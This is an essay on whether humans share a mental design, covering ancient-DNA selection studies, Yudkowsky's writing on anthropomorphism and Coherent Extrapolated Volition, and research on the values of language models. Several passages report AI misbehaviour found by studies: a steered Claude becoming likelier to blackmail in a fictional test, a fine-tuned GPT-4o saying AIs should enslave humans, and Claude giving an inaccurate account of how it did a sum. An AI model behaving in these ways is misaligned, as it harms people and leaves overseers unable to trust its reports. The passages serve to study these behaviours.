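Researchers who study living people can only infer past selection from its traces. With ancient DNA from enough skeletons, they can track how an allele's frequency changed over time. Reich's laboratory posted a first large study in 2024, based on 8,433 ancient people. The published version, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), covers 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the last 18,000 years, as well as 6,438 modern people.

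Migration is the main difficulty. When herders from the steppe moved into Europe about 4,500 years ago, the frequencies of almost all alleles changed, whether or not the alleles were useful. The researchers therefore fitted this model to each of 9.7 million variants:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + st + g

Here p is the frequency of the allele in the population a person belonged to, α is a constant, t is the time when the person lived, and s is the strength of selection. The term g is the contribution predicted from the person's genetic relatedness to the rest of the sample. If s differs clearly from zero after g has accounted for ancestry, the allele's frequency has tended to change in the same direction in many places and periods, as it would under selection.

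Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome that were more than 99% likely to have been under selection. At a looser threshold they found 7,689, and they expect about half of these to be real. The median strength of selection at the 479 places was 0.86%, measured as the advantage of having two copies of an allele over having none. At that strength, an allele would rise in frequency from 10% to about 33% in ten thousand years. Selection of this kind accounts for only about 2% of changes in allele frequency. Migration, chance and fluctuating selection explain most of the rest.

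The number of variants under selection is less certain than the existence of selection. Colbran and colleagues applied a different test to 7,244 people from five regions and found 24 clear signals of selection in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas and none in South Asia or Africa. Their count for Europe differs from those of other studies mostly because the teams set different thresholds. Colbran and colleagues think many more variants were under weak selection, but they say nobody has settled how accurately those variants can be identified.

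The number from Reich's laboratory is also hard to reconcile with the fact that almost no alleles are found in all Europeans and no East Asians, or the reverse. In 1,500 generations, an advantage of 1% on the same scale would raise an allele's frequency from 5% to 99%. If selection had been this common and this steady since the two populations separated, there should be many such alleles.

Akbari and colleagues give two explanations. Selection probably intensified after farming began, as Hawks had argued. It also changes direction. For example, an allele that raises the risk of severe tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost 0% to 9% between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to 3%. About two thirds of the alleles that selection favoured are much too old to have been rising steadily since they first appeared.

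This matters for psychological unity because a complex mechanism can evolve only if one allele after another spreads to almost everyone. Selection that keeps reversing can change a population considerably without spreading any allele that far. If Europeans had evolved a complex mechanism that East Asians lack, the genes for it should be among the alleles that nearly all Europeans and almost no East Asians carry, and there are hardly any of those. Data on the oldest lineages are much more limited, because DNA survives poorly in hot climates and few ancient African genomes are available.

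### Scores for schooling and intelligence

Most of the well-supported signals of selection are in bodily traits. Akbari and colleagues found that the selected parts of the genome contributed more than five times as much as expected to the heritability of blood, immune and inflammatory traits. The figure was 1.2 times for behavioural traits and 1.0 for psychiatric and neurological traits, neither clearly different from chance. The immune result is likely due to infectious disease becoming more common and killing many people during this period, according to *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* (2026).

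But selection on behaviour could be spread over so many variants that no single one stands out. Akbari and colleagues looked for such selection using polygenic scores, which add up the alleles a person carries, each weighted by its association with a trait in living people. They tested whether the average score had changed over time by more than ancestry and chance would explain. The table gives some of the changes, in standard deviations of the score among people today.

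| Trait used to build the score | Change over ten thousand years |
|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 |
| Smoking | −0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |

One gene accounts for about half the change in the score for skin colour. The changes in the scores for intelligence, income and schooling are spread across far more of the genome, and disappeared only after the researchers removed between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome from the analysis. These three changes mostly happened more than 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume showed no sign of selection.

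### Ancestry can look like selection

If tall people from one region replace short people from another, the average height score rises even if height never affected anyone's survival. Ancestry can also bias the association studies used to build the scores, because people with different ancestry may also differ in diet, wealth or schooling. Tiny biases at thousands of variants then add up to a large difference in the total score.

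Akbari and colleagues used height to demonstrate the problem. An ordinary regression gave overwhelming evidence that the height score had changed over time (p = 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹), but the evidence vanished when they corrected for ancestry. They also rechecked 38 places in the genome, outside the main immune region, that earlier studies had reported as selected. Of these, 20 failed their test, mostly because of population mixture. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* (2024) describes a strong signal of selection in Native Americans, at genes that process fatty acids, that turned out to be largely an artefact.

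Two further checks supported the change in the schooling score. Alleles associated with more schooling in East Asians also tended to become more common in ancient West Eurasia, which a bias from European ancestry can't easily explain. Associations measured within families, where siblings have the same ancestry, gave a result in the same direction, but the evidence was weak. Selection therefore probably acted on some of these alleles, though these checks don't show which of their effects it favoured.

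### Modern scores in ancient people

Polygenic scores predict less well in living people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the study behind the score. One reason is that most variants in a score are associated with the trait only because they are usually inherited with a nearby variant that affects it. Hawks notes that these patterns of linkage differ between populations, including past ones, so a score for an ancient skeleton is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. *The evolution of skin pigmentation-associated variation in West Eurasia* adds that a variant may have had a different effect in the past, when it acted in a different environment and alongside other genes.

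Reich told Patel that the hunter-gatherers of Europe score three standard deviations below the modern average on the predictor of intelligence test results, while early farmers score at the average. Taken literally, that would put a typical hunter-gatherer's ability below that of 99.9% of modern Europeans, which is implausible because these people survived by skills that take years to learn. Scores of this kind are least reliable for comparing distant populations. The selection test avoids the worst of the problem because it looks for trends within populations of similar ancestry, but it still assumes that the alleles had roughly the same effects throughout.

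### What selection may have favoured

Very few people went to school in the Bronze Age, so selection is unlikely to have favoured schooling itself. Alleles associated with schooling today are also associated with body fat, walking pace, wealth and women's age at first birth. Akbari and colleagues found that the alleles that raised the schooling, income and intelligence scores overlapped strongly with those that lowered the scores for diabetes-related traits. Selection on metabolism could therefore have raised the schooling score as a side effect. The researchers also tried to separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from the rest, and found signs of selection on both parts, with no significant difference between them.

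Such a score can change for reasons other than ability. In Iceland, the schooling score fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation in a century. Reich told Patel that the signal for schooling disappears after controlling for the age at which women have their first child. He speculated that the alleles might influence planning or the willingness to postpone things. Hawks thinks people who chose to live in large, growing societies left the most descendants, and that any alleles slightly correlated with this choice became more common as a result.

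### Moving a population along an existing dimension

In the earlier example, a trait like extraversion depends equally on 10,000 variants, each with a frequency of 50%. The number of trait-raising alleles a person carries, out of 20,000, has a standard deviation of about 71, so selection can move the average by one standard deviation by raising each variant's frequency to 50.35%. This doesn't require any new allele to appear or any allele to reach fixation. About one person in six in the old population already scored at or above the new average, and their minds worked in the same way as everyone else's.

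A polygenic score also couldn't detect a new mechanism if there were one. Researchers build it from differences among living people, so it leaves out genes that are the same in all of them, including those that a complex mechanism depends on. The evidence against new mechanisms comes from the shortage of fixed differences between populations and from the minds of people with mixed ancestry.

A population can change over time without becoming more different from other populations. Colbran and colleagues found that 12 of their 31 signals also appeared, more weakly, in at least one other region. Hawks describes a preprint in which Alison Barton and others at Reich's laboratory found 40 selected variants in 1,800 genomes from eastern Eurasia. Its title refers to "convergent natural selection" at both ends of the continent. Farming may have pushed separate populations in similar directions, but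 nobody has shown this for behavioural traits.

A large shift in the average of a trait could still change a society a great deal, even if every mind in it kept the same design. If 2.3% of people had a temper so quick that they answered an insult with violence, and the average then moved one standard deviation in that direction, the share would rise to 16%. Others would have to be more careful, carry weapons or pay for protection.

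The measured changes probably reflect smaller changes in the traits themselves, because a polygenic score captures only part of a trait. If a score explains 10% of the differences between people, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a rise of only about 0.23 standard deviations in the trait, which would increase the 2.3% to 3.8%. The true change could be larger, since selection may also have acted on variants that the score misses, or it could be close to zero if the alleles had different effects in the past.

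With enough time, selection can also push a trait beyond the population's original range. Breeders in Illinois have selected maize for oil since 1896 and raised the kernels' oil content from about 5% to about 20%, far above any plant they started with, though the kernels still have the same parts. A similar change in the threshold of a mental mechanism could make it respond to almost everything or almost nothing.

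## What human similarity says about minds that are not human

Selection can greatly change the settings of human mental mechanisms, but people share those mechanisms because they inherited the same genes. An alien or a computer program inherits none of those genes, yet people still expect it to feel and want what humans do. In 2001, Yudkowsky analysed how AI and human psychology might differ in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, and he developed his explanation of this expectation in a series of essays in 2008.

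### Robots that lose their temper

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky writes that people don't ask whether a stranger is capable of joy, just as they don't check a room for oxygen before walking in. Every powerful intelligence people have dealt with was human. A feature that all humans share never makes a difference in those dealings, so people stop noticing that a mind could lack it.

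In *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), Yudkowsky describes how people predict each other. A brain is too complicated to predict from its parts, so people use their own as a model. They imagine being in the other person's position and notice what they feel, such as anger or fear. Yudkowsky calls this empathic inference, and it works because both brains contain the same machinery. When someone tries it on a mind with different machinery, it still gives an answer, which feels just as natural even if it is wrong.

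One of Yudkowsky's (2006) examples is Agent Smith, the supposed AI in *The Matrix*. As he describes the scene, Smith is cool while he interrogates the hero, but under stress he vents his disgust with humanity, and his face shows it. A human who represses his feelings behaves this way, but a program without disgust would have nothing to repress. Illustrators for old science-fiction magazines made a similar mistake when they drew monsters carrying off beautiful women. They found the women attractive and didn't consider whether a giant insect would have any reason to.

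Yudkowsky and Nate Soares find the same error in some warnings about AI. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a web supplement to their book on AI, they reject the prediction that AIs will take revenge for having to work without pay. Vengefulness and a sense of fairness depend on particular circuits in human brains, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could be highly intelligent without them.

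Yudkowsky's point about films still holds, even though facial expressions seem less universal than he assumed. A scowling robot may be modeled on Western actors in particular, which is even narrower than modeling it on humans in general.

His example of a designer with no feelings at all is natural selection, which has built complex machinery without joy or anger. *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) notes that it doesn't anaesthetise dying animals, because that would not help them reproduce. Natural selection is evidence that complex design can arise without emotion. But it doesn't plan or form beliefs, so it is much weaker evidence that a thinking being could do without emotion.

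The chess computer Deep Blue is a closer comparison. In 1989 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, said that no machine would ever beat him, because chess requires intuition and imagination. In 1996 Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him, which he called a "wonderful and extremely human move", and a year later it beat him in a match. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that it found such moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions, without the passion for chess that a human player needs in order to advance.

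Chess is a narrow task, though. A commenter on the 2008 essay suggested that feelings such as laziness and a sense of beauty guide human thought, so any efficient thinker might need something similar. But it might need only something that serves the same function. For example, a rule for when a program should abandon a line of search could replace boredom in that one respect without having its other effects.

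### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about "the space of possible minds" in 1984. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and argues that there are infinitely many. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky pictures this space as a map on which all humans fit into one tiny dot. A wider region around the dot contains minds that are smarter than humans but still recognisably people. Beyond that region are the minds that those might grow into, and then all other possible minds.

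He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask what "AIs" will want. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, whereas "AI" is more like a label for everything outside such a class. Engineers can also change many parts of a design at once, so the limits that gene-by-gene evolution places on human variation don't apply to machines.

Yudkowsky considers minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, of which there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion. A claim that all of them do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying that all minds do something or that none do.

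This argument is about what is possible and doesn't give the probability that a particular AI will be humanlike. If kindness required 100 of the trillion bits to have particular values, only about one design in 10³⁰ would be kind, and someone choosing designs by tossing coins would almost certainly never find one. But developers don't choose designs at random. A commenter on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012) asked about the AIs people could practically invent in the near future, which are a tiny part of the space. How common a trait is among those AIs depends on how people build them.

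### Eight billion people and one observation

Suppose that all eight billion people dislike being cheated. This looks like overwhelming evidence that any intelligent being would dislike it too. There are two explanations to compare. On the first, intelligence as such produces the dislike. On the second, a mechanism that humans inherited from common ancestors produces it, and other intelligent beings may lack it. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations according to

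new odds = old odds × P(evidence | first) / P(evidence | second)

where each P is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. Both explanations predict that practically everyone will dislike being cheated, so the fraction is about 1. Someone who gave the first explanation a 20% chance before surveying humanity should still give it 20% afterwards. Once one human has the trait, common descent already leads us to expect it in the rest.

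The first human does provide some evidence. If half of all intelligent species would dislike being cheated even if the first explanation were false, finding the trait in one species doubles the odds of that explanation, from 1:4 to 1:2. This overstates the evidence, because people choose which traits to ask about by looking at themselves, and do not ask whether all minds share a feeling that humans have never had.

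If human agreement comes from common descent, it is no evidence that intelligence itself produces human values. This removes one reason to expect other minds to agree with us, but it doesn't show that they will disagree. The 20% has not fallen, and a particular mind might share a human value for some other reason. Yudkowsky also expects an AI to be indifferent to people unless its makers succeed in making it care, a claim that requires further premises about how AIs come to have goals.

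The argument doesn't depend on the details of the genetics. In *[SEQ RERUN] The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2012), one commenter thought the original essay was more wrong than right but agreed with its moral. Even if the strongest claims about differences between sexes, races and cultures were true, human minds would still occupy a very small part of the space of possible minds. If humans agreed because of something else peculiar to them, such as a shared history or body, their agreement would be equally poor evidence about minds without it.

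### Relatives and species with similar problems

Common descent does support inferences about other animals. A reader of *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* asked where cats belong on the map of possible minds, since they also have an amygdala and a prefrontal cortex, and whether there is a psychological unity of mammals. There probably is for old mechanisms such as fear, but not for recent ones such as language. However, similarities among mammals are no more independent evidence about minds in general than similarities among humans are. Joy in dogs and people, for example, may come from a single common ancestor.

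The same trait evolving in separate lineages is much better evidence. If the alternative is that only half of intelligent species have a trait, finding it in three unrelated ones multiplies the odds that they all have it by eight. *Sympathetic Minds* argues that sympathy, at least, might evolve more than once. Yudkowsky distinguishes it from empathy, which only predicts what someone feels. A sympathetic parent also hurts when the child hurts, and so helps in many situations without a separate instinct for each. Sympathy also helps to win and keep allies. He thinks a significant fraction of intelligent alien species might have it.

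The logic of returning favours is not peculiar to humans. Suppose a favour costs the giver c and benefits the receiver b, and the two will meet again with probability w. If each stops helping a partner who cheats, continuing to help pays when

wb > c

If the benefit is three times the cost, the chance of meeting again, w, must exceed one third. This holds for vampire bats that share blood and for any aliens who trade favours, but the formula specifies only behaviour. Aliens might feel nothing for their partners and keep their bargains out of fear of reprisal or, as a reader of *Sympathetic Minds* suggested, because of a code of clan honour. The formula also gives a species no reason to help those it will never need again, for whom w is close to zero.

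Human desires also show how loosely selection determines motives. Selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness until the twentieth century, and people use contraception. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why evolution produced brains that would invent condoms. The usual answer is that selection favoured desires that led to children in ancestral conditions. Another species could have solved the same problems with different desires. The commenter who expected any social intelligence to have some way of dealing with politics was probably right, but that intelligence's politics might not involve pride or resentment.

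Sympathy might even arise without selection for it. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, from the AI company Conjecture, considers an agent that learns to predict which situations bring it reward. If the agent represents another's pain much as it represents its own, it may treat both as bad, even if its original goals are purely selfish. This is plausible for a learner that generalises smoothly. But a better learner could learn to tell the two situations apart, and would have reason to if helping others reduced its own reward. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI could predict people with a separate model instead of putting itself in their position.

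### Learning from humans

People sometimes propose giving an AI human values by bringing it up in a loving family. Yudkowsky argued against this in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a television story in which a captain pries a lever off an alien ship and expects it to make his own ship dematerialise. A kind upbringing is like the lever, because it works on a child only through machinery the child already has. It would not give human values to a fish, or to an AI built without that machinery. Responding to an environment takes extra machinery even in simple cases. An animal that grows thick fur in response to cold needs more genes than one that always grows it, since it must also detect the cold.

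Language models learn from people differently than children do. Developers start with a network of random numbers and adjust billions of them until the network predicts human writing well. They then train it further to give answers that people prefer. A child's upbringing acts on machinery that evolution built, whereas this training builds the machinery itself. So a language model could acquire humanlike responses without starting from a humanlike design. But the training rewards any mechanism that produces the right text, and that mechanism may differ from the one that produced the text in human writers.

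### The values that language models express

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, compared values directly by putting the same questions to several models and a sample of 285 Americans. The models' answers were more altruistic than people's when the interests of an individual and a group conflicted. Both models and people judged harmful actions more severely than equally harmful inaction, but this bias was stronger in the models. Most models, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Cheung and colleagues attributed the models' biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

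Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a whole system of preferences. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and gave each outcome x an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model fitted the choices of larger language models better, which means that their choices were more consistent. Some of the preferences were ones that few people would defend. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

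That ratio is less reliable than it sounds. The team assumed that the value of lives grows with the logarithm of their number. If a is the model's sensitivity to numbers and d is its preference for one country, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). With d = 0.23, the rate is ten to one if a = 0.1, but only 1.6 to one if a = 0.5. A large ratio may therefore come from a slight bias in a model with little sensitivity to the number of deaths. Forcing a choice also hides indifference, because a model with no preference between two outcomes still has to pick one.

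Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell doubt that such tests measure stable values. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), they tested whether models have the values of particular cultures. The results changed with the format of the questions, and a model that resembled a culture on some topics didn't reliably resemble it on others. This makes any single score for "human-likeness" hard to trust, but it doesn't prove that models have no values, since humans also answer surveys inconsistently.

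A score also depends on which humans the model is compared with. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues compared GPT's answers to an international values survey with those of people in 65 countries. The greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (r = −0.70).

Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied ordinary use instead of tests in *Values in the Wild* (2025). They used Claude to analyse 308,210 of its own conversations and found 3,307 different values in its replies. The most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. These are human values, but they are the ones people expect from a good professional adviser. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of these conversations and strongly resisted them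 in 3%. Such conversations give little information about what a model would do if it had power over the person it was advising.

### The same answers from different mechanisms

A model can reproduce human judgements without having the mechanisms that produce them in humans. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), for example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the total, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, instead of the one it had used.

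The same problem arises for a model that imitates the results of psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological theories did. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied that predicting choices does not explain them. In their tests, Centaur could recall 256 digits, while a person can recall about seven. Centaur therefore reproduces many human choices without the usual limits of human memory.

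Sometimes a model contains something that acts a little like a human mechanism. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to blackmail someone in a fictional test. Strengthening the pattern for calm made blackmail less likely.

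This resembles the film robot that cracks under stress. But the model had learned from a vast amount of writing by and about people who crack under stress, so the result doesn't refute Yudkowsky. It does show that a machine can acquire some of the effects of an emotion from text. The researchers didn't claim that the model feels anything, and a pattern that represents a character's desperation doesn't necessarily have the other functions that desperation has in an animal trying to survive.

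Further training on a narrow task can also change the values a model expresses on unrelated subjects, which would be strange in a person. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. In some, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

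This result also has a more humanlike interpretation. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that such training activates internal features associated with villainous characters. The model may have learned from human writing that someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, and taken on that role. If so, it understands human character well but is not firmly attached to any one character. Wang and colleagues restored the earlier behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

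### What "human-like" could mean

Calling a mind human-like can mean that it behaves as humans do, has the same functional design as a human mind, or has a human origin. Similar behaviour supports predictions about situations like those already observed, but it is a poor guide to new ones, where two mechanisms that used to produce the same behaviour may produce different behaviour.

A shared functional design lets us infer much more. If two minds have the same mechanisms for producing concern or anger, those mechanisms should respond to new events in the same way, as long as they developed under similar conditions and have similar settings. This is the only sense of similarity that directly supports inferring shared values, and even then people with the same design can want incompatible things. A human origin matters because it can be a reason to expect a shared design. Genetic descent is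 a strong reason, and learning from human writing is a much weaker one.

An accurate, detailed copy of a human brain, running on a computer, would have the original's functional design even though it had no genes. At first, it would presumably love the same people and hold the same grudges. But its mental mechanisms would soon produce different results, because it might never be hungry and could meet duplicates of itself. Someone could also edit the copy to push its temper or its trust far beyond the human range, as breeders pushed the oil content of maize far beyond its original range.

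The best guide to a social alien's mind would be the problems its ancestors faced. It would probably have some way to detect cheats and choose allies, but it might do this without caring about those allies. The best evidence of whether it cared would be how it treated those who could neither repay nor punish it. The aliens might also disagree with each other, because recombination keeps a design uniform only in a species that mixes its genes as humans do. A species that reproduced by budding could contain several kinds of mind.

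A language model learns from human writing to behave much like humans across a wide range of conversations. A considerate answer is therefore good evidence that the model will give considerate answers to similar questions. But the model's design is mostly unknown, and it differs from ours in some of the places where researchers have looked. To conclude that the model shares the concern that leads a person to give such answers, researchers would have to find the mechanism that produces its answers. They would also have to show that this mechanism still makes the model considerate when it could gain by ignoring someone's interests and has no human example to follow.

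## Whether a shared design gives humans shared values

The genetic argument for a shared mental design supports only the claim that humans share motivational mechanisms. It doesn't show that these mechanisms give them similar values. Two people can share mechanisms for pity, anger and love of their children and still have different values, because what a mechanism produces depends on its settings and on what the person has learned. People whose values differ today might still come to agree if they all knew more and thought for longer, but the genetic argument doesn't show this either.

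### A proposal that needs agreement

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal people should give an AI far more powerful than themselves, assuming they knew how to give it one. He distrusted lists of moral principles, because the programmers who wrote them might be wrong and everyone else would have to live with their mistake. His alternative, usually called CEV, was for the AI to work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

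Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

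CEV does the same for everyone. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Agreement here is not a majority vote. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. (Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that they might not belong in the first version at all, because they could make it too hard to replace the rules with better ones.)

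CEV therefore relies on agreement after reflection, but doesn't assume it. Yudkowsky wrote that if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must fail visibly and safely. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the procedure as superposing the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole species and looking for what has the most coherent support. These equilibria are the states people might reach once their principles and judgements no longer conflict. If people would still disagree about most things after reflection, a working CEV would do very little, though it might still prevent human extinction, to which nearly everyone objects.

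### When two people really disagree

Yudkowsky's theory of morality relies on agreement after reflection in a different way. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that if "wrong" means "forbidden by the speaker's own morality", people can't disagree about abortion. If Bob says it is wrong and Sally says it isn't, both may be correct about their own moralities.

Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) that Bob's morality is more like a calculation than a list of his opinions, and that Bob can be mistaken about its result. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or his upbringing may influence him in a way he would reject. When Bob and Sally argue, each assumes that most people would come to agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments. If their two calculations would give the same answer about abortion, at least one of them is now mistaken.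 If the calculations would give different answers, Bob and Sally are mistaken in thinking they mean the same thing by "wrong".

On this account, a moral argument between two people is about something only if they would agree after reflection, at least on the point at issue. Yudkowsky thought we should hardly ever deny that another human meets this condition. He wrote that even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, when fully informed, the psychopath would choose to take a pill that made him care about others. Commenters pointed out that many ordinary people might take a pill with the opposite effect. Another commenter asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that, with full information, he would take a pill to change his orientation. The pill test shows which changes a person would accept, but it doesn't show that the person who differs from the majority is the one who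 is wrong.

Chappell answered that Bob could be mistaken even if he were too stubborn for any argument to move him. In his view, moral claims appeal to standards that all fully *reasonable* beings share. If so, Bob and Sally can disagree no matter what human reflection would produce, but their common standard comes from reason rather than from a shared human design.

In *Interpersonal Morality* (2008), Yudkowsky appeals directly to psychological unity. In his example, Dennis and four other people find a pie, and Dennis insists that fairness entitles him to all of it. The others have no reason to adopt his rule. People usually put their demands in a general form that others can accept, and Yudkowsky thinks this works among humans because they share enough values. As evidence, he suggests that a reader can tell what a moral tale from a distant culture is arguing for, even without agreeing.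 But a person can understand a goal without sharing it. A commenter noted that we can work out in great detail what natural selection favours, though it is nothing like a human mind.

A month earlier, Z. M. Davis had commented on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* that the essay seemed to be leading up to an argument for an objective human morality. Davis objected that what all humans share can't settle a dispute between two of them, because nobody could hold a view truly contrary to human nature. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was not meant as a premise for that argument.

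In *Interpersonal Morality*, he also says that the amount of moral agreement today is little evidence of how much there would be if everyone knew all the facts. People might disagree because someone is mistaken or hasn't yet heard an argument, and learning more could also reveal that people only seemed to agree. By this reasoning, surveys of moral agreement can neither undermine his position nor support it.

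### Parents with the same love and different children

A shared mechanism can produce conflict. A commenter on the 2008 essay objected to CEV on this ground, arguing that if people all want to promote their own ends, their desires will overlap little. Love of one's children is the clearest case, because the same mechanism makes each parent favour their own child.

Suppose Anna and Ben each have a sick child, and there is only one dose of medicine. Each values saving their own child at 1 and saving the other's at 0.1. They have exactly the same psychology and know the same facts, yet they want opposite things, and thinking more about the facts won't change that.

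They might still agree on a procedure, such as a coin toss, which is worth 0.55 to each of them. If they are equally strong and a fight has a 20% chance of spilling the medicine, fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, so both prefer the coin. But if Anna would win nine fights out of ten, fighting is worth 0.73 to her, and she has no selfish reason to accept the coin. Such an agreement depends on bargaining power unless Anna also cares about fairness.

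Many people care about fairness, and many would accept a general rule that lets all parents favour their own children within limits. Yudkowsky suggested something similar when he wrote that humanity's extrapolated wishes should determine a few universal background rules, not every detail of people's lives. Parents' preference for their own children is therefore a strong objection to the claim that people want the same outcomes, but a weaker one to the claim that they could endorse the same rules.

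### Different amounts of pity

Another commenter on the 2008 essay argued that we learn nothing useful about pity from psychological unity. Everyone may be able to feel pity, but the amount they feel ranges from none to some unknown maximum, so we can't infer from the universal mechanism how much a given person will feel.

That goes too far, because from a shared mechanism we could at least learn what tends to increase or reduce pity. But the commenter is right about the amount, and differences in amount can put people on opposite sides. Suppose a tax would reduce each taxpayer's well-being by one unit and spare a stranger ten units of suffering. A voter who weighs the stranger's suffering at 20% of their own counts the benefit as 2 units and votes for the tax. Another who weighs it at 5% counts the benefit as 0.5 and votes against, and neither has made an error that more information would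 correct.

Yudkowsky would reply that CEV also counts people's wishes about what kind of person to be. He distinguishes "human" from "humane", by which he means what humans wish they were. Many people would like to be kinder, so reflection might increase pity in those who have little. But the wish to be kinder has to come from motives a person already has. Someone who feels almost no pity may not want more, in which case reflection would increase the difference between that person and everyone else.

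### Values that people learn

People also learn much of what they value, so it is hard to say which of a person's wishes an extrapolation should start from. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to know how a very large random board would develop in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. Both may be driven by curiosity and a desire for respect, but agreement this abstract doesn't settle whether an AI should provide game animals or computers. If the hunter-gatherer first has to learn mathematics, his final wishes may depend more on his teachers than on him.

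John Wentworth, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), separates what people value from what they have learned to call good. He identifies values with the yearning, or "yumminess", that people feel when they imagine something they want. He uses "goodness" for the messages people spread about what *others* should value. Some of these messages help people trust each other, while others mainly make children easier to manage. Values and goodness can conflict, as when a society condemns a gay man's attraction to men and he feels ashamed but is still attracted to them. Wentworth advises people to check which rules of goodness serve their long-term interests before abandoning any, because someone who ignores them all may end up friendless, broke or in prison.

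If Wentworth is right, we can't tell from societies' moral codes whether their people have similar values. But Steven Byrnes replied that people internalize some social norms. He described a twelve-year-old girl who is thrilled by a crop top worn with giant sweatpants. She got the idea from older teenagers and celebrities, but her enthusiasm is real. Wentworth agreed that something learned becomes part of a person's values once it produces the feeling by itself. If so, the same mechanism for absorbing norms will give people different values in different places.

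Other readers questioned whether the feeling is the right thing to measure. One said he feels only annoyance when shopping for a sick friend, though he firmly believes in doing it. Another imagined a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and has learned that it is wrong. On Wentworth's account, the sadist values the torture, and the prohibition is only an obstacle. Wentworth replied that the sadist would still have practical reasons to hold back, such as keeping his friends. He added that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do it. Most people would want reflection to give some weight to the sadist's belief that torture is wrong. CEV is meant to do this by including the wish to be a better person, but it has no formula for weighing that wish against the pleasure.

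### Mistaking one's own mind for everyone's

Bob and Sally each assume that most people would end up agreeing with them. Scott Alexander gives reasons to distrust such assumptions in his essay "Generalizing From One Example" (2009). He retells a nineteenth-century dispute over whether people literally see pictures in their minds. Francis Galton questioned people in detail and found that some had vivid mental images while others had none. Each group had supposed that everyone was like them, and those without images had taken talk of the "mind's eye" for a figure of speech. Alexander himself couldn't bear noise, and a housemate thought he was oversensitive. He thought the same of her because she insisted on tidiness.

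Psychologists have measured this tendency. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated on average that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused estimated that 33% would.

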